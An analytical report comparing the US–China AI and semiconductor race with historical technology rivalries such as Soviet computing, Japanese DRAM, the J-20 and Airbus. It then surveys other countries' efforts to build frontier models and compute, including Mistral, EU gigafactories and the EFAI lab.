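Soviet generals worried about the next generation of American weapons. Some wanted a crash programme in microelectronics on the scale of the 1950s nuclear effort, but the economy was stagnating and the armed forces already took an enormous share of it. In October 1986 Gorbachev told the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, that the country would lose another round of the arms race "because we are already at the limit of our capabilities".

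### How far China resembles the Soviet Union

In chips, China today looks much like the Soviet Union did, but in AI models it does not. The table combines the Soviet record with the estimates for China from earlier sections.

| Measure | Soviet Union | China |
|---|---|---|
| Lag in chips | About 5 years (1986) | About 4 years |
| Domestic output compared with the American leader or industry | 5% of the number of computers (1970) | Less than 4% of Nvidia's AI compute, for Huawei (2026) |
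| Lag in finished systems | 7–8 years for mainframes | Average of 7 months for AI models (2023–25) |

The market is one reason for the difference. The CIA estimated that the Soviet economy peaked at 57 per cent of the size of America's in 1970, and even that was probably too high. China's economy is over 60 per cent of the size of America's at market exchange rates, and larger than America's after adjusting for prices. The adjusted figure is probably the fairer one to compare with the Soviet estimate, because the rouble had no market exchange rate. Chinese companies also make phones, computers and cars for customers worldwide, so Chinese chip factories have the large civilian demand that Zelenograd lacked. Demand for AI itself is weaker, since Chinese AI firms earn far less from customers than their American rivals do.

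Trade gives China bargaining power that the Soviet Union never had in electronics. Moscow exported mainly raw materials and could do little to hurt Western computer companies. China used its rare earths in 2025 to regain access to some Nvidia products, and it still buys many foreign chipmaking tools. But both governments have kept out technology they could have bought. Beijing refused to let in most of the Nvidia H200s that Washington approved, much as Moscow chose to stay at a distance from the American computer industry.

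The Soviet system of targets has no close equivalent among Chinese AI developers. Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba compete for users who can switch to another model the same day, and a developer that falls behind can lose its customers and investors. The experts who met in 1986 already doubted that the Soviet Union would reform even as much as China had.

China also has much more contact with foreign researchers than the Soviet Union did. Soviet scientists read Western journals but seldom worked with Western scientists, and Goodman found that the Soviets contributed little of practical importance in return. Chinese organisations employ more of the world's top AI researchers than American ones do, and American companies build products on Chinese open-weight models. These contacts could weaken as American laboratories publish less and fewer researchers move to the United States.

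The analogy works best for chip controls. As with CoCom, restrictions on production equipment do the most damage, because a country that can't buy the machines must learn to build them as well as the chips. Some of the workarounds are also similar. Soviet engineers built processors from several simple chips, and Huawei combines smaller dies and links thousands of weaker chips together. The Soviet record suggests that such methods can supply a few high-priority projects but are unlikely to match the leader's volume.

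Chinese developers have avoided most of the consequences so far because they can train on Nvidia chips and learn from foreign methods. The Soviet Union could get IBM's software almost as easily, but many of its computers had too little memory to use it well.

The Soviet case alone can't show which of China's advantages matters most, because the Soviet Union lacked all of them. If the tighter American rules on rented chips force Chinese companies to train their best models on domestic ones, the Soviet experience will become a better guide to how far they fall behind. DeepSeek's failed attempt to train a model on Huawei's chips is an early warning. But unlike a Soviet computer plant, Huawei has customers who can go elsewhere, so it has a strong reason to fix the problem.

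## Other powers that lost, kept or gained technological parity

Other rivalries can help separate the causes of the Soviet decline, because the countries that fell behind or caught up had some of the advantages the Soviet Union lacked.

### Britain after 1870

In 1880 Britain was still the world's largest manufacturer. By 1913 the United States and Germany had both passed it, according to estimates by the economic historian Paul Bairoch.

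| Share of world manufacturing output | 1880 | 1900 | 1913 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 22.9% | 18.5% | 13.6% |
| United States | 14.7% | 23.6% | 32.0% |
| Germany | 8.5% | 13.2% | 14.8% |

The older explanation is that a country pulls ahead by dominating a leading sector, meaning a new and fast-growing industry, early on. It earns monopoly profits and keeps its lead until the industry matures and competitors copy it. On this view, Britain declined because it missed the new industries of the late nineteenth century, above all chemicals, electrical equipment and steel. Synthetic dyes are the standard example. The English chemist William Perkin made the first commercially successful one in 1856, but by 1913 German companies produced more than four-fifths of the world's supply.

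Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, disputes this account in his book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). If dominance in chemicals had been decisive, he argues, Germany should have become the leading economy. Instead, the United States overtook Britain in productivity, even though Americans bought most of their dyes from Germany and had fewer eminent scientists.

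Ding's own explanation is about general-purpose technologies, which keep improving and have uses in almost every industry. For this period he picks the machine tools that cut metal into interchangeable parts. Factories could use much the same lathes and milling machines to make rifles, sewing machines, bicycles or cars. The gains from such a technology go to the country that adopts it most widely, and they come decades after the invention because companies have to reorganise their work around it.

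That country needs many competent engineers more than a few brilliant ones. American states founded colleges that taught practical engineering, and engineering societies agreed on standard sizes for screws and other parts, so an engineer trained in one industry could work in another. Britain had superb inventors but relied on apprenticeships and trained few engineers in colleges.

Ding's evidence does not rule out other causes. American companies had a huge home market and cheap raw materials, and high wages gave them a strong reason to buy machines. A period's general-purpose technology is also much easier to identify a century later than at the time.

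Ding thinks governments are making the leading-sector mistake again with AI. In an interview with The Wire China, he argues that they worry about the wrong parts of the race and that the United States is better than China at spreading important technologies through its economy. This contradicts the common view that America builds the best models but China is better at putting AI to work.

But his theory explains which country becomes the strongest economy, and a different country could have the best AI models. German dye companies held their lead for about forty years while the United States became the richer country. They lost much of it only when the First World War cut off their exports and the American government seized their patents. A country can therefore lead a demanding industry for decades without becoming the dominant power.

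### Japan in the 1980s

Japan is a harder test for Ding's argument because in the 1980s it led the semiconductor industry, which many people then considered the most important. *Trade Politics and the Semiconductor Industry* (Irwin, 1996) gives the market shares.

| Market | United States | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| All semiconductors, late 1970s | Over 60% | Under 30% |
| All semiconductors, mid-1985 | About 45% | About 45% |
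| DRAM, 1978 | 70% | Under 30% |
| DRAM, 1986 | 20% | 75% |

DRAM is the standard working memory of computers, and today's high-bandwidth memory consists of stacked DRAM dies. DRAM suited newcomers because its design was fairly simple, customers could swap one company's chips for another's, and companies won by making large volumes with few defects. Japanese chipmakers also had a ready market, since most were divisions of electronics companies and consumer electronics accounted for 47 per cent of Japanese demand for chips in 1984, compared with 8 per cent in the United States.

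A new generation of DRAM appeared about every three years, so companies had little time to earn back what they had spent on research and factories. When demand fell in 1985, they cut prices to keep their factories busy. American chipmakers accused Japanese companies of dumping, or selling below a fair price.

In a 1986 trade agreement, the Japanese government promised to stop the dumping of Japanese chips in the United States and other countries, and to help foreign companies win 20 per cent of Japan's chip market within five years. The Reagan administration decided that Japan was breaking its promises and in March 1987 announced tariffs of 100 per cent on $300 million of Japanese goods. Foreign companies reached a 20.2 per cent share of Japan's chip market at the end of 1992.

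The rules on dumping worked as a minimum price. *The impact of the 1986 US-Japan semiconductor agreement* (Baldwin, 1994) concludes that this harmed American industry more than Japan's. Japanese companies made about 90 per cent of the memory chips, so they collected most of the extra profit. The minimum price didn't apply inside Japan, so computer makers there could buy memory more cheaply than their American competitors. DRAM prices rose sharply in 1988, American computer companies organised against the rules, and the two governments dropped them in 1991.

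Japan lost its lead in chips, and its share of the world market fell from a peak of about half in 1988 to about a tenth in 2019, according to its economy ministry. South Korea took much of the memory business. Samsung entered the DRAM market in 1983 with a design licensed from the American company Micron, kept investing through the slumps, and was the largest producer by the early 1990s. Many Japanese companies were still making very durable memory for mainframes when the market moved to cheap memory for personal computers.

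Taiwan entered the chip industry by making chips that other companies had designed. TSMC, founded in 1987 with money from the Taiwanese government and the Dutch company Philips, allowed American designers such as Nvidia to sell chips without owning factories. Meanwhile, Intel had given up DRAM to concentrate on microprocessors, and the United States regained the largest share of the world chip market in the early 1990s.

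Ding argues that Japan was never close to overtaking the United States as an economic power, because American companies and offices adopted computers more widely and American universities trained many more people to program them. That may explain why leading in memory chips didn't make Japan the leading economy. Samsung's investment and the shift to personal computers better explain why Japan then lost the memory business too. The strong yen and Japan's financial crash in the early 1990s made that decline worse.

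Japan also tried to leap ahead in AI. In 1982 its government began the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year programme, costing about $400 million, to build computers for logical reasoning. The computers worked, but ordinary microprocessors improved so fast that hardly anyone needed the specialised machines. The project had money and good engineers, but the government had committed them to the wrong design.

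The 1986 agreement is weak evidence about today's export controls on China because it regulated prices and market shares but left Japan free to buy any machine or design it wanted. South Korea's success is more relevant to middle powers. It came to dominate memory chips, an essential component, without ever matching the United States across the whole industry, and American AI companies still depend on Samsung and SK Hynix for them.

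### Germany after 1933

A government can drive out in months a large body of experts that took decades to train. In April 1933 the Nazi government passed a law dismissing Jewish civil servants and political opponents, including university staff. German universities soon lost well over a tenth of their physicists, chemists and mathematicians. One of them, Hans Bethe, later led the theoretical division of the American atomic bomb project. During the war, Allied bombers destroyed many buildings at the same universities.

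Waldinger (2016), in *Bombs, brains, and science*, used the dismissals and the bombing to compare the value of people with that of buildings and equipment. Researchers usually can't separate the two by comparing universities, because good departments attract both talented people and money for laboratories. But the dismissals depended on how many Jewish or politically unwelcome scientists a department happened to employ, and bomb damage depended largely on where the bombs fell. Waldinger could therefore compare departments that lost many people or buildings with similar departments that lost few, and follow their published research for decades.

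Losing 10 per cent of its scientists lowered a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations in the short run, and losing 10 per cent of its buildings and equipment lowered it by 0.05. If output followed a bell curve, the loss of scientists would move a department from the middle to about the 42nd percentile of departments, and the loss of buildings and equipment would move it to about the 48th. Departments recovered from the bombing but not from the dismissals, and losing the most eminent scientists did the most damage.

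The fourfold difference probably doesn't carry over to AI, because a mathematician in 1935 needed little more than a desk and a library. Under the formula Tadepalli applied to Anthropic, a company would progress about 5.6 per cent more slowly (1 − 0.9^0.55) if it lost a tenth of its research labour and about 4.6 per cent more slowly (1 − 0.9^0.45) if it lost a tenth of its research chips, which would make people and chips about equally important.

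The difference in recovery is more relevant to AI. After the war, universities could replace buildings and instruments, but not scientists of Hans Bethe's calibre. The United States could likewise replace lost chips within a few years, while researchers it drove away might settle in Europe or China and train their successors there. The comparison is less clear for China, because export controls restrict its ability to replace advanced chips.

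### Copying battleships and copying fighter jets

Bethe and his colleagues took their knowledge with them. In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019), Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli argue that moving knowledge this way has become harder, because no single person now understands a whole advanced weapon. They compare Germany's response to a new British battleship before the First World War with China's attempt to match an American stealth fighter.

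In 1906 the British navy introduced HMS *Dreadnought*, which was faster than older battleships and had the firepower of two or three of them. Germany was badly placed to respond. It had bought most of its warships from Britain until 1876, and Alfred von Tirpitz, who headed its naval programme, had obstructed research on turbines and ignored early reports of the new design. Yet Germany had comparable ships within three to five years. Its armour was better, since six inches of the Krupp company's steel stopped about as much as eight inches of British armour. Gilli and Gilli cite figures showing that 2.45 per cent of British shells and 2.3 per cent of German shells hit their targets at the Battle of Jutland in 1916.

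China had many more advantages when it tried to match the F-22, an American stealth fighter that entered service in 2005. Hackers working for China took about fifty terabytes of data from Pentagon servers, including designs for stealth aircraft. China also obtained the wreck of an American stealth plane shot down over Serbia, bought Russian engines to study, and spent about $22 billion on engine development between 2010 and 2015. The J-20 entered service in 2017 with weak engines and a shape that radar could detect more easily than the F-22's. Despite the knowledge China had acquired, the J-20 was perhaps only 16 to 30 per cent cheaper than the F-22.

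Gilli and Gilli attribute the contrast to complexity. A combat aircraft had hundreds of parts in the 1930s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. If each part had a 99.999 per cent chance of working and the aircraft needed all of them, an aircraft with 300 parts would work 99.7 per cent of the time, and one with 300,000 parts only 5 per cent. Real aircraft have backups for many parts, but the example shows why engineers have to find and fix so many tiny flaws.

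Much of the knowledge of how to do this is tacit, meaning people learn it by experience and can't fully write it down. More than 6,000 engineers worked on the F-35, a newer American fighter, so a spy or defector could supply only a fragment of what they knew. Even the original maker can lose such knowledge. In the 1980s the American government made a material for nuclear warheads. When it later wanted more, most of the experts had left, and it spent ten years and over $90 million relearning how to make the material.

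The political scientist Robert Farley replied to Gilli and Gilli in The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019). He agrees that stealth is hard to copy, but thinks the *Dreadnought* is the wrong comparison because its designers mostly combined existing technologies in a new way. In his view, a better modern equivalent is precision-guided weapons, which China has mastered. Farley also notes that they leave out patents and export controls, and say little about legal arms sales, which may spread knowledge better than hacking does.

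His objection weakens the general claim that imitation has become harder, because the kind of technology, rather than the century, may explain the difference between the cases. It does little to weaken the explanation of the J-20's troubles. In a reply in The Diplomat, *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019), Gilli and Gilli note that even a 0.1 per cent chance of engine failure is too high for a single-engine fighter.

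Other critics argued that a determined enough government will always find a way. In an interview with Gady (2019), *Andrea and Mauro Gilli on Why China Can’t Steal Its Way*, Mauro Gilli answered that China had been working on such engines since the 1980s and that they still exploded in ground tests.

China has since made much progress. In 2026 the J-20 began entering service with the Chinese engine its designers had always intended for it, according to 19FortyFive's *The J-20 Stealth Fighter Spent Years Flying On Borrowed Engines*. On paper the engine is more powerful than the F-22's, though nobody outside China knows how reliable it is. *China’s Upgraded J-20A Stealth Fighter Makes Its Zhuhai Debut* (Newdick, 2026) reports that the J-20 fleet is growing quickly. *The evolution of Russian and Chinese air power threats* (Bronk, 2026) finds that Chinese air power posed a fundamentally different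 level of threat to American dominance in 2025 than five years earlier.

Frank Kendall, the US Air Force secretary until January 2025, still thinks American aircraft are generally more sophisticated than China's. He told Altman (2026, *How China's Stealth Technology Stacks Up*) that China's newest designs may not be quite as good, but he wasn't sure.

The forecast that China would not catch up soon was right, but it held for less time than its tone suggested. China took 21 years from the F-22's entry into service to field the J-20 with its proper engine, while Germany took three to five years for the battleship. Complexity seems to have lengthened the lag without making it permanent.

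Chinese AI models, which are on average seven months behind the leaders, look more like the German battleships, because their developers can learn much of what they need from the leaders and a model that makes occasional mistakes is still useful. China's chip industry looks more like its fighter programme. ASML's most advanced lithography machines contain about 100,000 parts, and a chip factory has to carry out hundreds of steps with hardly any errors. A stolen blueprint would therefore give SMIC only limited help, as fifty terabytes of data did for the J-20.

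### Nuclear weapons

Farley classes the spread of nuclear weapons as "discretionary" because many countries could master the technology but only some have chosen to. The number of states with nuclear weapons has grown from one in 1945, the United States, to nine now.

| State | First test, or estimated date |
|---|---|
| United States | 1945 |
| Soviet Union | 1949 |
| Britain | 1952 |
| France | 1960 |
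| China | 1964 |
| Israel | About 1967 (never declared) |
| India | 1974 |
| Pakistan | 1998 |
| North Korea | 2006 |

The American monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted four years, partly because Soviet spies inside the bomb project passed on its designs. British scientists had worked on the American bomb, but in 1946 Congress stopped the sharing of nuclear secrets, even with allies, and Britain built its own. Some very poor countries later built nuclear weapons too.

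Yet nuclear weapons spread more slowly than many people expected. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that as many as 25 states might have them in the 1970s. Most states that could have built a bomb decided against it, often because they had an American security guarantee or had signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty. South Africa built six bombs and later dismantled them. Controls on enriched uranium and plutonium, the materials that are hardest to make, also slowed the spread. The number of states that have a technology can therefore be much lower than the number that could get it.

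Russia and the United States own nearly 90 per cent of nuclear warheads, so the nuclear field is bipolar in stockpiles. It is multipolar in deterrence, because a state with a few dozen warheads can deter either of them. A simple bomb is about as destructive today as it was in 1945, so a latecomer only has to reach a fixed technical level.

For most purposes, no fixed level of AI is enough. In cyber defence, for example, last year's model may not be good enough. A state with a small nuclear arsenal can deter a rival with a large one, but a weaker AI model doesn't give a state the same protection against a rival with a stronger model. The nuclear case would become a better guide if some level of AI turned out to be enough for a state's security, whatever its rivals had. Many more states could then reach that level, and governments might try to limit the spread of chips as they limited enriched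 uranium.

### Airbus

American companies dominated the market for large airliners in the 1960s. No European country had a big enough industry or home market to compete alone, so France and West Germany created Airbus in 1970. Spain joined the next year and Britain in 1979.

Governments lent Airbus most of the money for its early aircraft, which it had to repay only from sales. It sold few at first. In 1977 Airbus let the American carrier Eastern Air Lines fly four A300s for six months without charge, and Eastern then bought 23. Airbus first delivered more aircraft than Boeing in 2003, 33 years after its founding.

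Airbus succeeded partly because it did not try to make everything. The first A300s used engines from the American company General Electric, so the Europeans did not have to develop the component that later gave China so much trouble. The partners divided the work by expertise, with British engineers designing the wings, for example. Airlines also had a reason to help, since a second supplier improved their bargaining position with Boeing.

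The United States complained for decades that the loans were unfair subsidies. A 1992 agreement limited them to a third of an aircraft's development cost, and the World Trade Organization later ruled that both Airbus and Boeing had received illegal support. The dispute led to tariffs, but the United States never cut off Airbus's supply of engines.

After Airbus entered the airliner market, Lockheed stopped making airliners in the 1980s and Boeing bought McDonnell Douglas in 1997. Boeing and Airbus have dominated since. A third competitor in AI might likewise replace a weaker one rather than create a field of many equal competitors.

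Supporters of a joint European AI laboratory often mention Airbus, but a similar European attempt in computers went much worse. In 1973 France's CII, Germany's Siemens and the Netherlands' Philips formed Unidata to compete with IBM. It collapsed two years later, when the French government decided to merge CII with an American-controlled company. Each partner had its own computers to protect, and IBM kept bringing out better ones.

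An AI consortium would face the same pace or a faster one. Airbus could sell the A300 for over thirty years, while developers replace a leading AI model within months. The consortium would also have to keep up with the leading companies' fast-growing spending on compute. But like Airbus, it could buy the component that is hardest to make from the United States, as long as the US government allowed it.

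### What the cases imply for AI

| Case | What seems to have decided the outcome | Implication for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Britain after 1870 | Wide adoption of machine tools and broad engineering training | The country with the best models may not gain the most from AI |
| Japan in memory chips | Cheaper new producers and a change in what customers wanted | A middle power can win one part of the supply chain without reaching the frontier |
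| German science after 1933 | The expulsion of experts | The United States could lose its lead by driving researchers away |
| Battleships and fighter jets | Complexity and tacit knowledge | China should find models easier to match than chips |
| Nuclear weapons | Political choice and a fixed target | More states could join if some fixed level of AI were enough |
| Airbus | Decades of shared funding and access to American engines | A coalition could join the leaders, but probably not quickly |

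Followers did best when the leading technology advanced slowly or when they could buy the hardest part from someone else. The AI frontier moves very fast, which makes it harder for any follower to catch up. Japan and Germany can buy the hardest part, Nvidia's best chips, as Airbus bought engines, but neither has a company with the experience to use them at the frontier. China has several such companies but can't freely buy the chips. This is one reason to expect China to stay second for now but have trouble taking first. It is also a reason to take a well-funded coalition of American allies more seriously than its members' current models would suggest.

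These cases are weak grounds for a forecast. People remember Airbus because it succeeded, and few remember Unidata, so relying on well-known examples can make pooled projects look more successful than they are. Studying only the failures would suggest that they never work. Each outcome also had several causes, and half a dozen cases are too few to separate them. South Korea, for instance, had patient investors, licensed technology and good timing, and there is no otherwise similar case that lacked just one of these.

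The verdict can also depend on when it is made. Someone writing about chips in 1988 would have called Japan the winner, and China's fighter programme looks much better in 2026 than it did in 2019.

The largest difference is that AI can help to design its successors, which battleships and memory chips did not do. Gilli and Gilli wrote in 2019 that AI could only complement the creativity and intuition of experienced engineers. But AI now does a good part of the research at the company METR studied, so it may soon supply some of the expertise that took China's engine makers decades to build up. That would help the leader first, then any follower with access to good models and enough chips to run them.

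## Attempts by other countries to build their own leading models

No third country had a frontier model in late 2026, though a French model wrote code about as well as the best Chinese open-weight models. Several other governments are paying for home-grown models, data centres or both. Most have only some of what a frontier developer needs.

### What a frontier model requires

A frontier developer needs advanced chips, the electricity to run them, good data, and people who have trained large models before. It also needs revenue that grows about as fast as its research costs, or a government willing to cover the difference.

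The newest French model, Mistral Large 4, shows how few chips and how little time a final training run can require. Mistral AI, whose science team has about 300 people, announced the model in October 2026. Franzen (2026), in *Mistral debuts Large 4 'Le Chonk'*, reports that the company trained it from scratch in about two months on 4,000 Nvidia Grace Blackwell chips in its own European data centres. The model has a trillion parameters but uses only 49 billion at a time, which makes it cheaper to run.

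On paper, a chip of this type does about 2.5 × 10^15 operations a second. If Mistral got 40 per cent of that, the run took roughly

4,000 chips × 10^15 operations a second × 5.3 million seconds ≈ 2 × 10^25 operations.

Renting the same computing power at the H100 prices used earlier would cost $30–45 million. Every country discussed below could afford that, though experiments and salaries cost much more.

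*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* counts a country as home to a frontier developer only if a company there has trained a model with at least 10^26 operations, a threshold from California law. In July 2026, Mistral and the Canadian company Cohere were below it according to outside estimates, and Mistral's Large 4 apparently is too. But most of the Claude models released in 2026 are also below it, according to Kaplan, so missing the threshold no longer shows that a developer is behind. Mistral is probably held back more by the number of experiments it can afford.

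### How good Mistral Large 4 is

Mistral spent three more weeks on reinforcement learning before it published Large 4's weights in late October, and the extra training raised the model's scores in coding and cyber defence, according to *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026). The table uses the results that Mistral published with the weights.

| Test | Mistral Large 4 | Best Chinese open model in the comparison |
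|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 2.0 (writing code that a project would accept) | 19.7% | 19.3% (DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (working at a command line) | 41% | 40% (GLM-5.3) |
| Artificial Analysis Cyber Index (finding and fixing security flaws) | 51% | 57% (DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) |

In blind comparisons of code, graders preferred Large 4 to Moonshot's Kimi K3 in 64 per cent of cases, but they preferred Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 to Large 4 in 78 per cent.

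In July, Kimi K3 was about a month and a half behind the American leaders on an index that favours coding. A model that matched K3 in late October would be about five months behind on the same kind of work. That would be a shorter lag than the roughly seven months calculated earlier for Mistral's 2025 model, and much firmer evidence that France can stay close.

Mistral chose the tests used in this comparison, and almost all of them cover just two subjects. Franzen warns that coding scores depend heavily on how testers set the models up, and that one benchmark's public leaderboard differs from Mistral's chart. The comparison also leaves out Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot published in November. Mistral has shown that a European company can match Chinese open models at coding for a time. It would have to do so for several generations, and in more subjects, before France looked like a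 third power in the race.

### The European Union's programmes

The EU's largest AI programme pays for computing power but leaves others to build the models. On 30 July 2026 the EU's supercomputing body, EuroHPC JU, invited companies to bid to build and run "AI gigafactories", which are very large data centres. Its announcement, *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026), explains that EuroHPC JU and several member states will together buy time on them for European users. eWeek's *EU Launches €10B Public Funding Push for Seven AI Gigafactories* (2026) reports that the plan is for up to seven sites, with up to €10 billion of public money and at least €20 billion of private investment. But Stan (2026) points out in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories'* that funders have committed only about €1 billion so far and that the chips will be American.

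The gigafactories will be small by American standards. Europe's largest existing public AI centres have around 25,000 advanced chips, according to the Publications Office of the EU. ITPro's *Applications open for EU AI gigafactories* reports that a gigafactory must eventually have at least four times as many, or about 100,000. Similarly, the next generation of frontier models is expected to need three to four times as many chips as today's largest centres have, according to a text from the Council of the EU. At about 2 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, 100,000 chips would use 0.2 gigawatts, a tenth of what OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. A gigafactory could easily handle a training run like Mistral's, but it could not also support a frontier company's experiments and customers.

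Bidding closed on 12 November, and the EU expects to choose the winners by early 2027. An EU envoy said Europe had 12 to 18 months to catch up (Euronews, *Europe has 12-18 months to catch up with US and China*, 2026). Some of the sites would probably open too late to meet that deadline.

Nineteen member states are also backing a programme worth more than €10 billion for AI in industry, as Krempl (2026) reports in *Europe’s billion-euro offensive*. If Ding is right about general-purpose technologies, the programme may do more for Europe's economy than a frontier model would, but it isn't an attempt to build one.

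### Programmes outside the EU

Britain has skilled researchers and a suitable supercomputer, but no independent company to use them at this scale. Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer in Bristol, has 5,448 Nvidia chips. It could repeat Large 4's training run in under four months if it did nothing else, but researchers in many fields share it. In 2025 the government set aside up to £500 million for a Sovereign AI Unit to support British companies. Many of the country's most experienced researchers work for Google DeepMind, whose American parent can pay them more than that budget would allow.

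The Canadian company Cohere sells models to businesses and governments, and has focused on models that customers can run on a few of their own chips. The Canadian government's C$2 billion computing strategy includes up to C$240 million for Cohere to spend on capacity in a Canadian data centre run by the American company CoreWeave.

Japan has money and strong engineering companies, but its developers have mostly made small models that handle Japanese well. In December 2025 Japanese media reported that the government would provide about ¥1 trillion ($6.4 billion) over five years to a new company whose backers included SoftBank and the Tokyo developer Preferred Networks. The company was to build a trillion-parameter model, a size Mistral reached less than a year later. The plan's $1.3 billion a year could pay for many training runs like Mistral's, but it is about a thirtieth of what Anthropic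 was spending on compute and infrastructure in late 2026.

South Korea runs its programme as an elimination contest. In August 2025 the government chose five teams, promised them chips and data, and asked for models that perform at least 95 per cent as well as the leading foreign ones. It dropped two teams in January 2026. One was Naver, the country's largest internet company, whose model included a component from Alibaba's Qwen. Many developers elsewhere reuse components in this way, but the government wanted a model that Koreans had built themselves. South Korea also has two of the three main makers of high-bandwidth memory, and Nvidia promised in October 2025 to supply the country with more than 260,000 chips. Outside the US, China and the EU, it probably has the best mix of industry, chips and trained people.

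In 2024 India approved a five-year AI programme worth about $1.2 billion. The government rents chips to Indian developers at a subsidised price, and lent 4,096 H100s to one of them, Sarvam AI. In February 2026 Sarvam released a 105-billion-parameter model built for Indian languages. India has a huge supply of engineers, but many of the best work for American companies, in India or abroad.

The Gulf states have the opposite problem. They have money and access to chips but have to recruit most of their experienced researchers from abroad. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates plan to invest over £100 billion in AI, according to Al Majalla's *Why the race to AI dominance has echoes of the Cold War* (2026). In November 2025 Washington allowed one company from each country, the Emirati G42 and the Saudi Humain, to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newest chips. That is nearly nine times as many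 as Mistral used for Large 4, yet neither country had released a model of similar standing by then.

Russia has experienced developers at Sberbank and Yandex, but sanctions stop it from buying advanced chips openly, and many specialists left after it invaded Ukraine in 2022. In November 2025 Sberbank released the weights of a 702-billion-parameter model. Russian developers have closely followed the designs of Chinese open models, which lets them skip experiments they lack the chips to run.

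### Data centres, chips and models

A country can host a lot of AI hardware but control very little of it. Modern Diplomacy's *Caught in the AI crossfire* (2026) warns that many middle-income states may host data centres without gaining any say over the technology. For each country, the table lists announced data centres of a gigawatt or more, taken from Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, and one large model from a developer in that country.

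| Country | Model and date | Parameters | Announced gigawatt-scale sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | GigaChat Ultra, 2025 | 702 billion | None listed |
| South Korea | SK Telecom's A.X K1, 2025 | 519 billion | 4 GW |
| Japan | SoftBank's Sarashina, 2025 | 460 billion | None listed |
| United Arab Emirates | Falcon 180B, 2023 | 180 billion | 5 GW |
| Canada | Cohere's Command A, 2025 | 111 billion | 3.6 GW |
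| India | Sarvam 105B, 2026 | 105 billion | 5 GW |
| Saudi Arabia | Humain's ALLaM, 2025 | 34 billion | 3.5 GW |

Parameter counts are a poor guide to quality, especially when comparing models from different years, and companies may never build some of the planned data centres. Even so, the countries with the biggest plans for data centres are clearly not the ones with the largest models.

In the United Arab Emirates, OpenAI and Oracle are to operate the first gigawatt of a 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, so that part of it will serve an American company's models. Falcon 180B, by contrast, is an Emirati model, but its developers trained it in Amazon's cloud. The Emirates own the model's weights and can run them anywhere, but they could not have trained a successor the same way without Amazon's permission.

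Mistral controls more of its own technology than most of these developers. It runs its own data centres and owns its model, so both would keep working after a cutoff. But it would still need new chips from Nvidia to train much larger models, and no European company makes a substitute.

### The case that the field will spread

Chatham House thinks four trends could give more countries competitive AI industries. First, military spending is rising. Chatham House expects rearmament to help AI companies in the EU, Britain, Israel, South Korea and Ukraine, much as defence contracts helped Silicon Valley grow during the Cold War. Second, American AI companies are working more closely with the Pentagon, which makes foreign governments wary of depending on them. Third, governments are becoming more willing to pay extra for suppliers they trust, even when the product is less mature. Fourth, investors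 may lose faith in the enormous sums going into frontier models. Spending would then shift toward cheap open models and their uses, where smaller countries are at less of a disadvantage.

The first three trends would bring companies like Mistral customers and the revenue most of them lack, but not the chips they need. Military customers also mostly want drones, sensors and software for particular jobs, which a company can build using someone else's model. The Silicon Valley precedent took decades, with a single government buying on a far larger scale than Europe's separate defence ministries do.

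A collapse in investment would help followers more directly, because the cost of building a leading model would rise more slowly. But Chatham House points out that governments might sustain the spending for strategic reasons. The United States and China would be best able to afford that.

### The case that it will not

Other analysts think the middle powers should give up on matching the United States and China. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that none of them can match the two countries alone, though together they can keep some freedom of choice. Low's *How Middle Powers Can Navigate the AI Duopoly* (2025) goes further, arguing that the decisive parts of the industry are already closed to smaller states, since a single chip factory can cost over $10 billion. Low recommends Singapore's approach of training people, testing AI in public services and hosting both American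 and Chinese companies. Even Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* treats dependence on the two leaders as unavoidable.

Large 4, released a year after Low wrote, is evidence against the strongest version of his argument. Model development has turned out to be much easier to enter than chipmaking. His argument holds up better for computing power.

Europe 2031, a scenario project on the continent's future in AI, estimates that Europe has about 5 per cent of the world's AI compute. It forecasts that this share will reach 8 per cent in 2028 and fall to slightly above 5 per cent in 2031. Europe's capacity would grow from 2 gigawatts at the end of 2026 to almost 21 in 2031, but the world total would rise to about 370. The United States would then have a little under 70 per cent of the total, China 15 per cent and all other countries together about 11 per cent.

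The forecast counts announced projects and assumes companies will build most of them. It also counts all data centres in Europe, including foreign-owned ones, so European developers would control less than 5 per cent. But it may miss projects that companies haven't announced yet, which matters more for 2031 than for 2027.

Some experts want a much larger share. *A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* (2026), whose contributors include the economist Philippe Aghion and the former EU commissioner Margrethe Vestager, sets a target of 15 per cent by 2030, as Stanciuc reports in *A Nobel laureate and a former EU commissioner* (2026). Europe 2031 explores the same share for 2031. By the lag formula used earlier, a 15 per cent share would cut Europe's lag from about a year to about six months if a single developer could use all of it.

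The target of 15 per cent of 370 gigawatts is about 56 gigawatts, 35 more than Europe is on course to have. At Epoch AI's estimate of $38 billion per gigawatt, the extra capacity would cost $1.3 trillion, nearly forty times the planned investment in gigafactories. Private companies would have to provide most of the money, and Europe 2031 assumes that many of them would be American, so Europe could reach the target and still have no frontier developer of its own.

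### A joint laboratory

Countries that can't afford to compete alone could share the cost. Supporters often call for a "CERN for AI", named after the particle physics laboratory near Geneva that European states fund together. When the EU first presented the gigafactories in 2025, an analyst quoted by Science|Business called them the right way to create one.

On 2 December 2026, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) with the European Commission, according to the Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026). EFAI will be a non-profit laboratory. Private partners have promised it €800 million over five years, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026), while Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* puts its initial funding at more than €1 billion. The participating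 states will also contribute 100 million chip-hours a year, according to Le Fil IA's *Sept pays européens lancent à Paris l'initiative EFAI* (2026).

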